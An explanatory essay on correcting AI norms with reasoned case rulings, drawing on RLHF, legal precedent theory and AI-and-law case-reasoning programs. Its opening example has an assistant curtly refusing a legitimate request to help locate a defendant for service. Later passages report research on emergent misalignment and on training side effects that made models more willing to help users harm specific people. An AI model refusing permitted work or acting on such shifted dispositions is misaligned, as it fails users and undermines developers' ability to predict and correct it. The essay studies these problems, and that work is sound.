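# Refining AI norms with reasoned case decisions instead of scalar ratings

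## What does it mean to correct an AI system by deciding cases?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. At that stage it makes a poor assistant, so its developers train it further, largely on judgments of its answers. Much of what people would call its norms, such as when it refuses a request or how bluntly it contradicts a user, comes from this later training. In most of these judgments, a person, or now often another model, only scores an answer or picks the better of two.

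Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, build up norms by deciding concrete disputes and giving reasons. Each decision becomes a precedent, which later judges must either follow or distinguish by showing that their case differs in a way that matters. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI training already shares this structure, with training data in the place of precedent. The parallel is loose in one important respect. A judge can reread an old opinion and argue about what it covers, but nobody can point to where a particular judgment ended up in a model, because training only shifts the model's internal numbers.

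*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes storing judged cases to complement high-level rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's model spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, to a constitution and the rulings that add detail to it. Whether using cases this way improves on scores depends on how a score changes a model.

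### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two answers to a prompt was better. They use these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

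The link between labels and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that the judge will pick the higher-scoring option. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when they differ by one point, and about 95% when they differ by three. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

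To fit the reward model, developers minimize the following loss over all their labels, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

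Reviewers may give answers scalar ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to keep only which answer was preferred and discard how strongly. Meta used the strength of the preference when training Llama 2, by subtracting a margin inside the loss (for example, 3 points when one answer got a 5 and the other a 2). It dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

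This pipeline is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, developers reward correctness directly. Many also use a language model as a judge where they once paid people. A widely copied prompt for such judges requires a short explanation before the verdict. A person or model has therefore often already written down a reason, but the preference data include only which response won.

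A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, and the reward model can attribute the preference to any feature that happens to accompany the preferred choice. Thousands of comparisons narrow the possibilities, but only for the kinds of situation they cover. For other situations, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the inference "underdetermined".

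### One answer, four corrections

Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "I'm suing Martin Hale over an unpaid loan and I have to get the court papers to him. Can you find his home address?" The assistant replies that it cannot share private information about individuals and says nothing else.

The request is ordinary. In California, a litigant who cannot find the other party may ask to publish a notice in a newspaper instead, but must first show a real attempt to find the person. California Courts' *Serving court papers* says this might include looking online, and Sacramento Superior Court's *Locating Someone for Service*, a leaflet for people without a lawyer, suggests writing to the last known address or hiring an investigator. But a stalker could type the same question. OpenAI's first model spec, announced in 2024, included "Protect people's privacy" among its general rules, but that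 rule alone does not settle what the assistant should do for Mr Hale's creditor.

A reviewer who thinks the refusal was wrong can give the answer 3 out of 10. The developer then knows that she disliked it, but can't tell whether she objected to the refusal, the curt tone or the missing advice about process servers.

She can also compare it with a second answer that offers to search public records, and mark the second as better. This preference label at least shows which way the answer should change. But the second answer was probably also longer and friendlier, and a reward model that learned to prefer longer, friendlier answers would fit the label perfectly.

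Or she can rule that the assistant should help in this case. This records the right outcome without judging tone or length, but she hasn't said which facts about the case made it right. The user gave a full name, was polite, and mentioned a debt and a court, and any of these might have mattered.

Finally she can rule and give her reason: "Help, because the user must serve legal papers."

The difference between a bare ruling and one with a reason shows up in the next few requests. Suppose a landlord has to deliver an eviction notice to a tenant who has moved out. Given the reason, the assistant should plainly help. Given only the ruling, the answer depends on whether the debt or the court mattered in the original case. Someone else wants to surprise an old school friend. The reason doesn't support helping here, but it doesn't forbid it either, since "help because of X" is not the same as "help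 only because of X". Then a man has to serve papers on a former partner who is hiding from him. The wording of the reason fully covers his request, but most reviewers would still want to treat his case differently, perhaps by having the assistant send him to a process server who need not tell him the address. A stated reason therefore rules out many readings of a ruling but still leaves more than one.

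### Cases, reasons and language

At least three things differ between the 3 out of 10 and the reasoned ruling, and each can vary independently of the others.

One question is whether the correction attaches to a case or to a rule. All four of the reviewer's corrections, including the score, attach to a case. In this sense, ordinary preference data are already a large collection of small case decisions. But they aren't precedents, because nobody files them and later decision-makers don't have to follow them or explain why not. Cases and rules also depend on each other. Caputo, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, notes that a rule such as "no vehicles in the park" takes its content from examples of its application, while the details of a case become useful only once somebody has indicated which of them mattered.

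Corrections also differ in whether they come with a reason. A decision on a case need not include one. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, for example, members of the public rate responses to each case on scales from 1 to 5. Rules can also come with reasons, as when a statute begins by stating its purpose.

The last question is whether the correction is in language, which is separate from whether it gives a reason. The word "Help" is language but gives no reason. A reviewer could also give a reason without writing anything, by ticking a box on a form labelled "legal duty to contact the person".

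| Correction | Attaches to | Reason given | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 10 | a case | no | number |
| Second answer better | a case | no | binary label |
| "Help." | a case | no | language |
| "Help." plus box 14 | a case | yes | language and a code |
| "Help, because the user must serve legal papers." | a case | yes | language |
| "Protect people's privacy." | a rule | no | language |

Real documents mix rules, cases and reasons. OpenAI's model spec pairs its principles with short examples, usually one compliant answer and one violation. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The violating answer opens with ethical questions, and a note beside it identifies this as the fault, which is close to giving a reason.

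Written critiques differ from scores in more than one way, which makes experiments comparing them hard to interpret. If a model trained on critiques does better than a model trained on scores, the reasons in the critiques may explain the difference, but so may the fact that a paragraph holds more information than a digit. The cleanest comparison in the table is between "Help" and "Help, because the user must serve legal papers", since the case, judge and medium are the same and only the clause giving the reason is added.

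### Predictable generalization

A correction is of little use if it fixes only the answer it addressed. The hope is that it generalizes, changing behaviour in cases nobody has ruled on. OpenAI concedes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike its training.

Generalizing predictably is a stricter demand than generalizing well. A correction generalizes predictably if the person who gives it can say beforehand how the trained system will act in new cases. Suppose two assistants each handle a hundred new requests for addresses. Assistant A gets 95 right, and its five mistakes follow no pattern anyone can find. Assistant B gets 85 right, and all fifteen mistakes are refusals of users who did not use the word "court", as the reviewer had predicted. A is better on average, but B is more predictable and easier to repair,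 because the reviewer knows what her next ruling must address.

The most direct way to measure this is to have the reviewer write down, before the test, the probability that the trained assistant will help with each new request. The Brier score then measures the accuracy of these forecasts as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 for helping, 0 for refusing). A forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the assistant helps and 0.81 if it refuses.

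So far such forecasts are not very good. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured what happened to 23 others. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast these side effects from a description of the experiment and the test materials, without the results. When the training used written demonstrations, its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the outcome, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Using the results of the same training on the other models as the forecast gave 0.71. Ignoring the target trait and assuming that the run would change the model as other runs had gave 0.58. Any test of reasoned corrections needs that kind of baseline, since a reviewer may forecast well only because all training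 changes a model in much the same way.

It also matters who can make the forecast. Predictable generalization, as defined here, concerns what a reviewer can predict when she has only her own ruling to go by. Much recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on the test prompts, taken before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers would be after it. That is useful to an engineer with access to the activations, but it does not help the reviewer.

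Forecasts can only be so accurate if training itself is erratic, so a second measure is how much training runs differ. Developers can train the same model on the same corrections several times, changing only the random seed (which fixes, among other things, the order of the examples), and count how often the runs disagree about a new case. If three out of five runs would give the landlord his tenant's address, the reviewer could not have predicted from the ruling which kind of run she would get. Such disagreement may be common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 openly available models became misaligned consistently across seeds. Hunter and colleagues had the resources for only one seed per run. Even so, 24 of their 240 main runs failed to shift the trait being trained by the small minimum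 the team had set.

The assistant may also generalize the ruling too narrowly and help only people who are suing over unpaid loans, or too broadly and hand out addresses to anybody who sounds as if they have a good reason. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 90 of the hundred test requests deserve help, an assistant that always helps scores 90%, even though it wrongly helps with the other ten. Before training, the reviewer should therefore sort the test cases into those her ruling covers and those it does not, then report wrongful refusals in the first group separately from wrongful help in the second.

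Correcting one trait can change others. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one. Training on demonstrations of cooperation also made all three models more willing to help a user harm or retaliate against a specific person, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Someone who trains an assistant to be more accommodating to litigants therefore has reason to check whether it has become more willing to help stalkers. The side effects depended on the training method as well. Those from rewarding a model with a judge's score for a trait correlated at only 0.42 with those from training it on written demonstrations of the same trait. None of these experiments compared corrections with and without reasons, so they don't show whether giving reasons would increase or reduce side effects.

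The central hypothesis is therefore that, given the same cases and the same amount of training, a judge can forecast a system's behaviour in new cases better after correcting it with reasons than with preference labels. In favour of this, a reason identifies the fact that mattered, whereas the learner has to guess it from a label. Against it, the learner may fit the text of the reason without coming to act on it, in which case the judge's forecasts would become more confident but no more accurate. Better average behaviour after training on reasons would not settle the question. To test the hypothesis, the judge has to write down forecasts before the system is run on the new cases.

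## How does one court decision bind the next?

When a common-law court decides a dispute, the judge normally writes a judgment that recounts the facts, identifies the legal question, argues for an answer, states it and says who won. A judgment can set a precedent only when the parties disagree about the law itself. Most judgments set none, because the parties dispute only what happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example from the law of trusts. A trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it to a person who pays nothing and doesn't know about the wrong. The beneficiary sues the recipient, and the court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back. That ruling is the ratio, which American lawyers usually call the holding. If the judge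 adds that a recipient who had paid the full price could have kept the property, that remark is obiter dictum, something said in passing, and does not bind later judges, because nobody in this case paid anything.

Judges seldom label the ratio, and later courts need not accept the exact wording even when they do. Often the hard part is deciding how general it is. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. Britain's highest court allowed her to sue the manufacturer, although she had no contract with him. The ratio could have covered only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure people if its maker is careless. Courts soon applied the decision to woollen underwear that had given its wearer a skin disease, which a ratio about drinks would not have covered. The reasoning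 in a judgment usually supports one level of generality over the others, whereas the result alone is consistent with all of them.

### Obeying a decision and learning from it

Under vertical stare decisis (Latin for standing by things decided), a lower court must follow the courts above it. Under horizontal stare decisis, a court follows its own earlier decisions, though it can usually overrule them if it finds them plainly wrong.

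In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer distinguishes following precedent from ordinary learning. If he boils an egg for six minutes and likes it, he will boil the next one for six minutes because that is the right time, not because he did it before. Judges can learn from earlier decisions in the same way. In 1960 New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a car buyer's signed waiver of the usual warranties. A judge in another state might find that opinion persuasive and decide a similar case the same way, but a lower-court judge in New Jersey has to follow it even if he thinks it is wrong. Caputo's comparison of training data to precedent omits this difference. Training changes what a model is inclined to answer, whereas precedent constrains a judge even if his own view has not changed.

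The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds replicability a more persuasive reason to follow a decision one believes is mistaken than equal treatment or people's expectations. Replicability is the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg's term for an outsider's ability to estimate how a court will decide from the past decisions and a knowledge of how judges reason. This is close to predictable generalization, except that any informed lawyer can make the forecast, not just the person who made the ruling. Equal treatment is a poor argument because one litigant's undeserved loss is no reason to inflict the same loss on another. Expectations can't justify the practice by themselves, because people are entitled to expect courts to follow precedent only if courts already do so or have some other reason to.

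Besides following or distinguishing a precedent, some courts may overrule it. Overruling declares the old decision wrong and normally changes the law for past events as well as future ones. Distinguishing leaves the old decision standing. Suppose a second recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but had relied on owning the property by using it as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it:

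- Earlier ruling: trust property + breach of trust + no payment → return it.
- Later ruling: trust property + breach of trust + no payment + harmful reliance → keep it.

Even a low court can distinguish a decision of the highest court, within two formal limits. Its ruling must keep every condition in the earlier ratio, and it must be consistent with the earlier result on the earlier facts. The reviewer from the previous section does much the same if she rules "Help, because the user must serve legal papers" in one case and then, in a later case, declines to give a man the address of a former partner who is hiding from him.

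### From poison to cars

Over many cases, these small moves can replace the category the courts started with. Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948) traced this process in decisions about whether a manufacturer must compensate someone who never bought anything from him.

In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), Wright had contracted with Britain's Postmaster General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and injured its driver. The English court rejected the driver's claim because Wright owed his duty under the contract only to the Postmaster General.

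Ten years later New York's highest court heard *Thomas v. Winchester*. Winchester's business had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract. The jar passed through two druggists to a Mrs Thomas, who took some and became gravely ill. She had no contract with Winchester either, but the court held him liable, reasoning that a mislabelled poison puts human life in imminent danger. It distinguished the coach case on that ground. From then on, the general rule against liability had an exception for dangerous things.

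The New York court then had to sort objects into the two groups. In 1870 it found no liability for a circular saw's flywheel that burst and killed the man using the saw, and in 1873 it found none for a steam boiler that exploded and damaged a neighbour's property. It held a contractor liable in 1882 for a badly built scaffold that gave way under a painter's workman, and a manufacturer liable in 1909 for a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. By this point "dangerous" described the category poorly. Poison is harmful even when prepared perfectly, but a scaffold is dangerous only if it is badly made, and the same is true of a flywheel.

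In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the defect by inspecting it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable. He read the poison, scaffold and urn cases as examples of a wider class. It covered products that would probably endanger life if made carelessly, and that the maker knew people other than the buyer would use without testing. Cardozo kept the old word "danger", but almost any manufactured product could now satisfy the test, so the exception had largely replaced the rule. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, reading the exception as limited to things that are dangerous in themselves.

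A forecaster who had read all the earlier judgments could reasonably have sided with Bartlett. In 1915 a federal appeals court in New York had considered much the same line of cases in a suit over a broken Cadillac wheel and decided for the manufacturer. It reversed its position in 1919, after *MacPherson*, although it had no duty to follow the state court on the question. Levi attributed such shifts to legal categories changing as courts apply them. The reasons stated in the earlier judgments limited what Cardozo could plausibly decide, but they did not determine which side he would take.

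### Which part of a decision binds?

The cases don't settle what Cardozo had to respect in the earlier decisions. It might have been the rules the courts announced, the results they reached, the way they weighed the arguments, or some principle that makes sense of all the decisions.

The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that a precedent binds only by laying down a rule. Sherwin writes that modern judges openly make law for future cases when they explain their decisions, whether they announce a formal rule or give reasons from which future outcomes follow. A rule's great advantage is that it can constrain a judge who disagrees with it. Similarity between cases cannot do this alone, since any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Schauer therefore points out in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that "treat like cases alike" is nearly empty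 until somebody supplies a standard of likeness. Alexander goes further in *Bad beginnings* (1996) and calls analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy".

The view that the ratio is a rule has trouble accounting for how judges distinguish cases. On this view, a judge who makes an exception for the borrower in the second trust case has changed the rule, yet lower courts routinely distinguish decisions of the highest courts. Alexander and Sherwin accept this consequence and treat distinguishing as partial overruling. Common lawyers instead assume that the law already contained distinctions the first court did not mention.

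Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, tried to save the rule account by treating distinguishing as a power to amend rules within the two formal limits given above. This explains how a lower court can alter a rule that it cannot abolish. Yet the limits are very weak. If the first case concerned a house, a judge who disliked the trust ruling could satisfy both limits by holding that recipients must return trust property unless it is a painting. Raz also suggested that a court should make only those changes the earlier court would have made, and Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. Either would make later decisions easier to predict, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts treat neither as a legal requirement. Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, rejects rule-based theories altogether.

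In 1930, Arthur Goodhart proposed that the ratio of a case is its material facts together with its result. His best argument is that some judgments contain little or no reasoning and still bind. If only reasoning could bind, a later court could decide a case with identical facts the other way. But under his approach, someone has to say which facts were material. In the trust case, the recipient paid nothing, and it is equally true that she paid less than a reasonable price and less than the best price the trustee could have got. These descriptions lead to different decisions about a recipient who paid half the value, and without the court's reasoning there is no principled way to choose among them. Training a reward model on preference labels raises the same difficulty.

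In 2005, Grant Lamond proposed that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. The ratio lists the considerations that were enough to win, given everything on the other side. This explains why a later judge may distinguish the case by relying on a new fact, such as the loan, which the first court never weighed, but not by relying on the recipient's good faith, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost. Likewise, the creditor's case did not involve danger to a partner in hiding, so the reviewer can refuse without contradicting her first ruling.

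The hardest case for Lamond's account is a judge who thinks the precedent was wrong. She already believes that the balance favoured the recipient, so even with a trivial new fact she would still side with the recipient. The reply is that she must ask whether the new fact strengthens the recipient's case. The loan might strengthen it, but the property being a house instead of a painting does not. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. The philosopher John Horty has since put the account into formal logic, which at least makes clear what the comparison requires.

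Under the most ambitious proposal, the later court asks which principles best fit and justify all the past results taken together, and applies those. Ronald Dworkin is its best-known defender, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describe his own theory as more complicated, since he also gave precedents an "enactment" force. He worked through an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, in which a woman suffered shock after seeing her injured family in hospital about two hours after a road accident. Earlier decisions had compensated people for shock at or near the scene. Dworkin's imaginary judge lists candidate principles and discards those that draw arbitrary lines or do not fit the earlier decisions. One of the two remaining principles compensates all foreseeable emotional injury. The other does too, except when the financial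 burden would be destructive and out of proportion to the fault. The judge then adopts whichever is morally better.

This explains why judges argue at length and cite many cases at once. It also suits a record like New York's, where Cardozo drew from the judgments a principle that no single one contained. But in ordinary practice a court must follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio. If the underlying principles were binding, analogies would bind too, and courts treat those as persuasive at most. Decisions would also be harder to predict, because when two principles fit the record, a forecaster would have to know the judge's moral views as well as the past cases.

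### What a stated reason commits the speaker to

These theories disagree about what binds a later court, but giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. Schauer developed this idea in two articles. In *Precedent* (1987), he observed that a judge's decision today becomes a precedent for later judges. She must therefore consider the future cases that people will group with the present one, and choose a decision she can accept for all of them.

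*Giving Reasons* (1995) argues that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. The decision "Help" settles one request, but the reason "because the user must serve legal papers" counts in favour of helping with every request of that kind. If a reviewer gives that reason and then decides against helping a landlord deliver an eviction notice, she owes an explanation. Perhaps his case involves a competing consideration, or perhaps she has changed her mind. If she has no explanation, it is fair to doubt that the papers were her reason for the first decision.

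A stronger consideration can override the commitment, as the case of the partner in hiding shows. But the reviewer cannot treat the need to serve papers as irrelevant the next time it comes up.

Some institutions avoid committing themselves by not giving reasons. American juries usually return verdicts without explanation, and the US Supreme Court declines most cases without saying why. This is sometimes prudent, because a person deciding one case knows little about the others her reason will apply to. Schauer later asked in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* whether a vivid case might even lead judges to make worse general rules. A reason helps other people predict later decisions only if the person giving it chose it with some care and means to stand by it.

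### Do the arguments in past cases help predict new ones?

In *What About the Precedent*, Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how much reasons matter in practice. They compared Goodhart's view with one they attribute to the English judge Lord Halsbury, that a precedent's arguments are binding and its facts are secondary.

The researchers used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court has no formal doctrine of stare decisis, but it follows its own past decisions closely enough for the comparison to make sense. Its judgments also put facts and legal arguments under separate headings. The researchers started with about 11,000 judgments in English and kept 9,585 that cited at least one other judgment in the collection. They trained on 7,627 of these and tested on 982.

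The task was to predict which of 30 Articles the court had found violated. One classifier, built on a language model called Longformer, saw only the facts of the new case. Another also saw the facts and outcomes of the cases that the judgment cited, and a third saw the arguments and outcomes of those cases. The team scored each by its cross-entropy on the $N$ test cases,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \ln p(o_c \mid \text{input}_c),$$

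where $p(o_c \mid \text{input}_c)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome of case $c$. Lower is better. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. Taking $e^{-H}$ turns the score back into a typical probability for the exact combination of violated Articles.

| Classifier saw | Cross-entropy (nats) | Improvement | Typical probability of the true outcome |
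|---|---|---|---|
| New case's facts | 2.99 | – | 5.0% |
| Plus precedents' facts and outcomes | 2.81 | 0.18 | 6.0% |
| Plus precedents' arguments and outcomes | 2.68 | 0.31 | 6.9% |

Arguments therefore helped about 1.7 times as much as facts, a statistically significant difference. The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for arguments, but its detailed results give 0.31. Both gains were small compared with the uncertainty that remained, as precedents' facts removed 6% of the uncertainty and their arguments 10%.

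The result favours the idea that reasons carry information which facts and outcomes lack, but the study's design weakens this evidence. The classifiers were given the precedents that judges cited in the judgment being predicted, a list that a real forecaster would not have. The team also cut the precedent text to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, although judgments in the collection cited about ten others on average. The arguments mention Articles of the Convention by name and the facts never do, so some of the advantage may come from learning which Articles were in dispute rather than from the reasoning.

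Results varied considerably between Articles. On freedom of expression, precedents' arguments removed 20% of the uncertainty and their facts 2%, compared with 17% and 10% on the prohibition of torture. Facts removed more uncertainty than arguments on the right to life (22% against 15%) and on freedom of assembly, where adding the arguments made predictions slightly worse. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges rely on matching facts when a legal concept is hard to define and no satisfactory test has emerged. If so, written reasons would be least useful for predicting decisions where norms are least settled. There were too few cases under individual Articles to test this properly, and the pattern may instead reflect the classifier's failure to capture the harder arguments.

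## How do computer programs argue from past cases?

The classifiers that Valvoda and colleagues trained took the raw text of precedents as input. An older family of programs uses cases that a person has reduced to a short list of legally relevant features, and produces arguments as well as predictions. Researchers in AI and law have built such programs since the 1980s, and the best-known ones cover only American trade secret law.

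A company that sues over a stolen trade secret must show that the information was valuable and that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant got the information by dubious means, such as bribery, or used it knowing it was confidential. Defendants typically answer that they developed the product independently, or that the information was available from legitimate sources.

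### HYPO and the three-step argument

Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built HYPO in the 1980s. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, a history of work that followed from it, Bench-Capon calls HYPO the field's most influential project. A program that compared only raw facts would miss what the scaffold and the coffee urn had in common in the cases before *MacPherson*.

HYPO therefore compares cases by dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case. Most dimensions have a range that runs from wholly favouring the plaintiff to wholly favouring the defendant. One is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff revealed the secret. Another is the plaintiff's security measures, graded in eight steps from minimal precautions up to nondisclosure agreements with employees. A few dimensions have no range. For example, a bribe helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help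 the defendant, so the dimension applies only when there was a bribe. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 past cases, far too few for the statistical methods of the time.

In *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.* (1979), a Massachusetts dispute about the manufacture of rivets, the outcome depended largely on whether USM's security was adequate. To analyze the case, HYPO first collects every past case that shares at least one dimension with it. It ranks one past case above another only if the first shares with USM's case every dimension that the second does, plus at least one more. *Space Aero v. Darling* shares three dimensions with USM's case and *Automated Systems* shares two, but HYPO doesn't rank *Space Aero* higher because its three dimensions don't include both of *Automated Systems*' two. The three top-ranked precedents, none ranked above another, are *Space Aero*, which the plaintiff won,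 and *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, which the defendants won.

HYPO then builds an argument in three steps.

1. For USM, it cites *Space Aero*, the only one of the three that a plaintiff won, and argues that USM should win too.
2. For Marson, it distinguishes *Space Aero*: USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. It can also distinguish on a shared dimension, for example if the stolen information saved the earlier defendant more time and money. It then cites *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries* as counterexamples.
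3. For USM again, it distinguishes the counterexamples and stresses any respect in which USM's position is stronger than that of a plaintiff who won. It can also look for a plaintiff who disclosed at least as much as USM and still won, which would show that disclosure isn't fatal.

The program gives the user the best argument for each side and the precedents that support it. It does not name a winner, so she has to weigh the arguments herself.

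### CATO and the differences that matter

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989. There he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO, a program for teaching law students to distinguish cases. They replaced dimensions with factors, which are either present or absent and always favour the same side. CATO had 26 factors, 13 for each side, and 148 cases.

Factors make cases easy to compare, but they limit what the program can argue about. CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who adopted security measures and another for a plaintiff who adopted none. The main question in the real case was whether USM's measures were good enough, and CATO cannot argue about that because the person who codes the case has to settle it beforehand.

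Only some differences between two cases count as distinctions. If the plaintiff cites a case that an earlier plaintiff won, the defendant can point only to a factor that helped the earlier plaintiff but is missing from the present case, or to a factor that helps the present defendant but was missing from the earlier case. Any other difference makes the present plaintiff's position stronger than the winning plaintiff's was.

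Even a usable distinction may not matter much, so Aleven and Ashley arranged the factors in a hierarchy. Each factor supports or undermines more abstract claims, which in turn bear on five legal issues. Suppose the defendant in the earlier case bribed an employee, while the present defendant lied to get the information. The present defendant can point out that he bribed no one. The plaintiff can play this down, because bribery and deception are both evidence of improper means. If the plaintiff can show only that the two products are identical, instead of a lie, the defendant can play the distinction up, because identical products suggest that he used the information but not how he got it.

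CATO stores each case as a set of factors and an outcome, without the judge's reasoning. The reasons come from the hierarchy, in which experts recorded why a factor such as a bribe matters, and the program applies their explanation to every case. CATO can argue from such cases only because experts explained the factors beforehand. By contrast, the reviewer who wrote "Help, because the user must serve legal papers" gave her explanation along with the ruling.

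### From arguments to predictions

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley turned this machinery into a predictor called IBP, for Issue-Based Prediction. It joins CATO's five issues into one formula, taken from a standard summary of American law:

$$\text{plaintiff wins} = V \wedge S \wedge \big(M \vee (C \wedge U)\big)$$

The information must be valuable ($V$) and the plaintiff must have tried to keep it secret ($S$). The defendant must also have either used improper means ($M$) or both been in a confidential relationship with the plaintiff ($C$) and used the information ($U$). IBP works out which side the factors favour on each issue, consulting past cases when the factors conflict, and puts the answers into the formula. It also gives some factors more weight than others. If only weak factors bear on an issue, IBP treats the issue as not raised.

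Brüninghaus and Ashley compared IBP with versions of the older programs and with standard machine learning on more than 180 cases. Bench-Capon gives these results:

| Program | Correct, all cases | Correct, when it answered | Cases with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.4% | 91.9% | 1 |
| Naive Bayes (simple statistics) | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0 |
| CATO | 77.8% | 88.8% | 22 |
| IBP, formula without past cases | 72.6% | 86.8% | 38 |
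| HYPO | 68.3% | 93.4% | 50 |

HYPO comes last only because it so often gave no answer, and neither HYPO nor CATO was meant to make predictions. Past cases clearly helped IBP, since the formula alone did much worse. But Naive Bayes, which constructs no arguments, came within five points of IBP using the same factors, so much of the predictive power seems to have come from the factors. Later programs got as many as 31 of 32 cases right. Their test set was small because most of the original case analyses were never released to other researchers.

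In all these tests, people had coded the factors by hand. Brüninghaus and Ashley also wrote a program, SMILE, to find the factors in written case summaries. Bench-Capon puts IBP's accuracy closer to 70% when it relied on SMILE's output.

### Can language models find the factors?

In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, Ashley (2026) calls programs built on hand-coded legal knowledge "passé". But he thinks factors and argument templates are still useful for prompting language models, which might also take over the coding from people.

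Coding short, clean texts for factors looks nearly solved. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had one model write passages of two to four sentences, each expressing one of CATO's factors, and had two other models check the labels. Human checkers agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 passages. This result somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, because the team had already discarded passages whose intended factor the checking models did not confirm.

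Zhang and Ashley mainly wanted to know whether the factors also show up inside a model. They ran the passages through three small open models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to detect each factor. It separated passages with and without each of the 26 factors almost perfectly. However, a classifier that only looked at words and word pairs did about as well, so the test can't show whether the models represent the legal pattern or just the vocabulary that goes with it. In the smallest model, the single internal feature that best detected "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant reverse-engineered it", although the law treats these as separate facts. Real judgments are harder than these passages because they run to many pages, combine several factors and report facts that the parties dispute.

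Having many factors at once is itself a difficulty. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tested language models on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as a short credit history or a stable job. In one set-up, a model received the new application and all the past ones in a single prompt and predicted the outcome. In the other, a model read each past application separately and extracted the relevant factors, and a fixed logical procedure then worked out the result. The single prompt did better when the new application contained few factors, and the second set-up did better only when it contained many.

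A more ambitious use of language models is to have them write the list of factors. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) gave models raw court opinions and had people lightly edit the results. The edited factors predicted outcomes moderately well, but not as well as those defined by experts.

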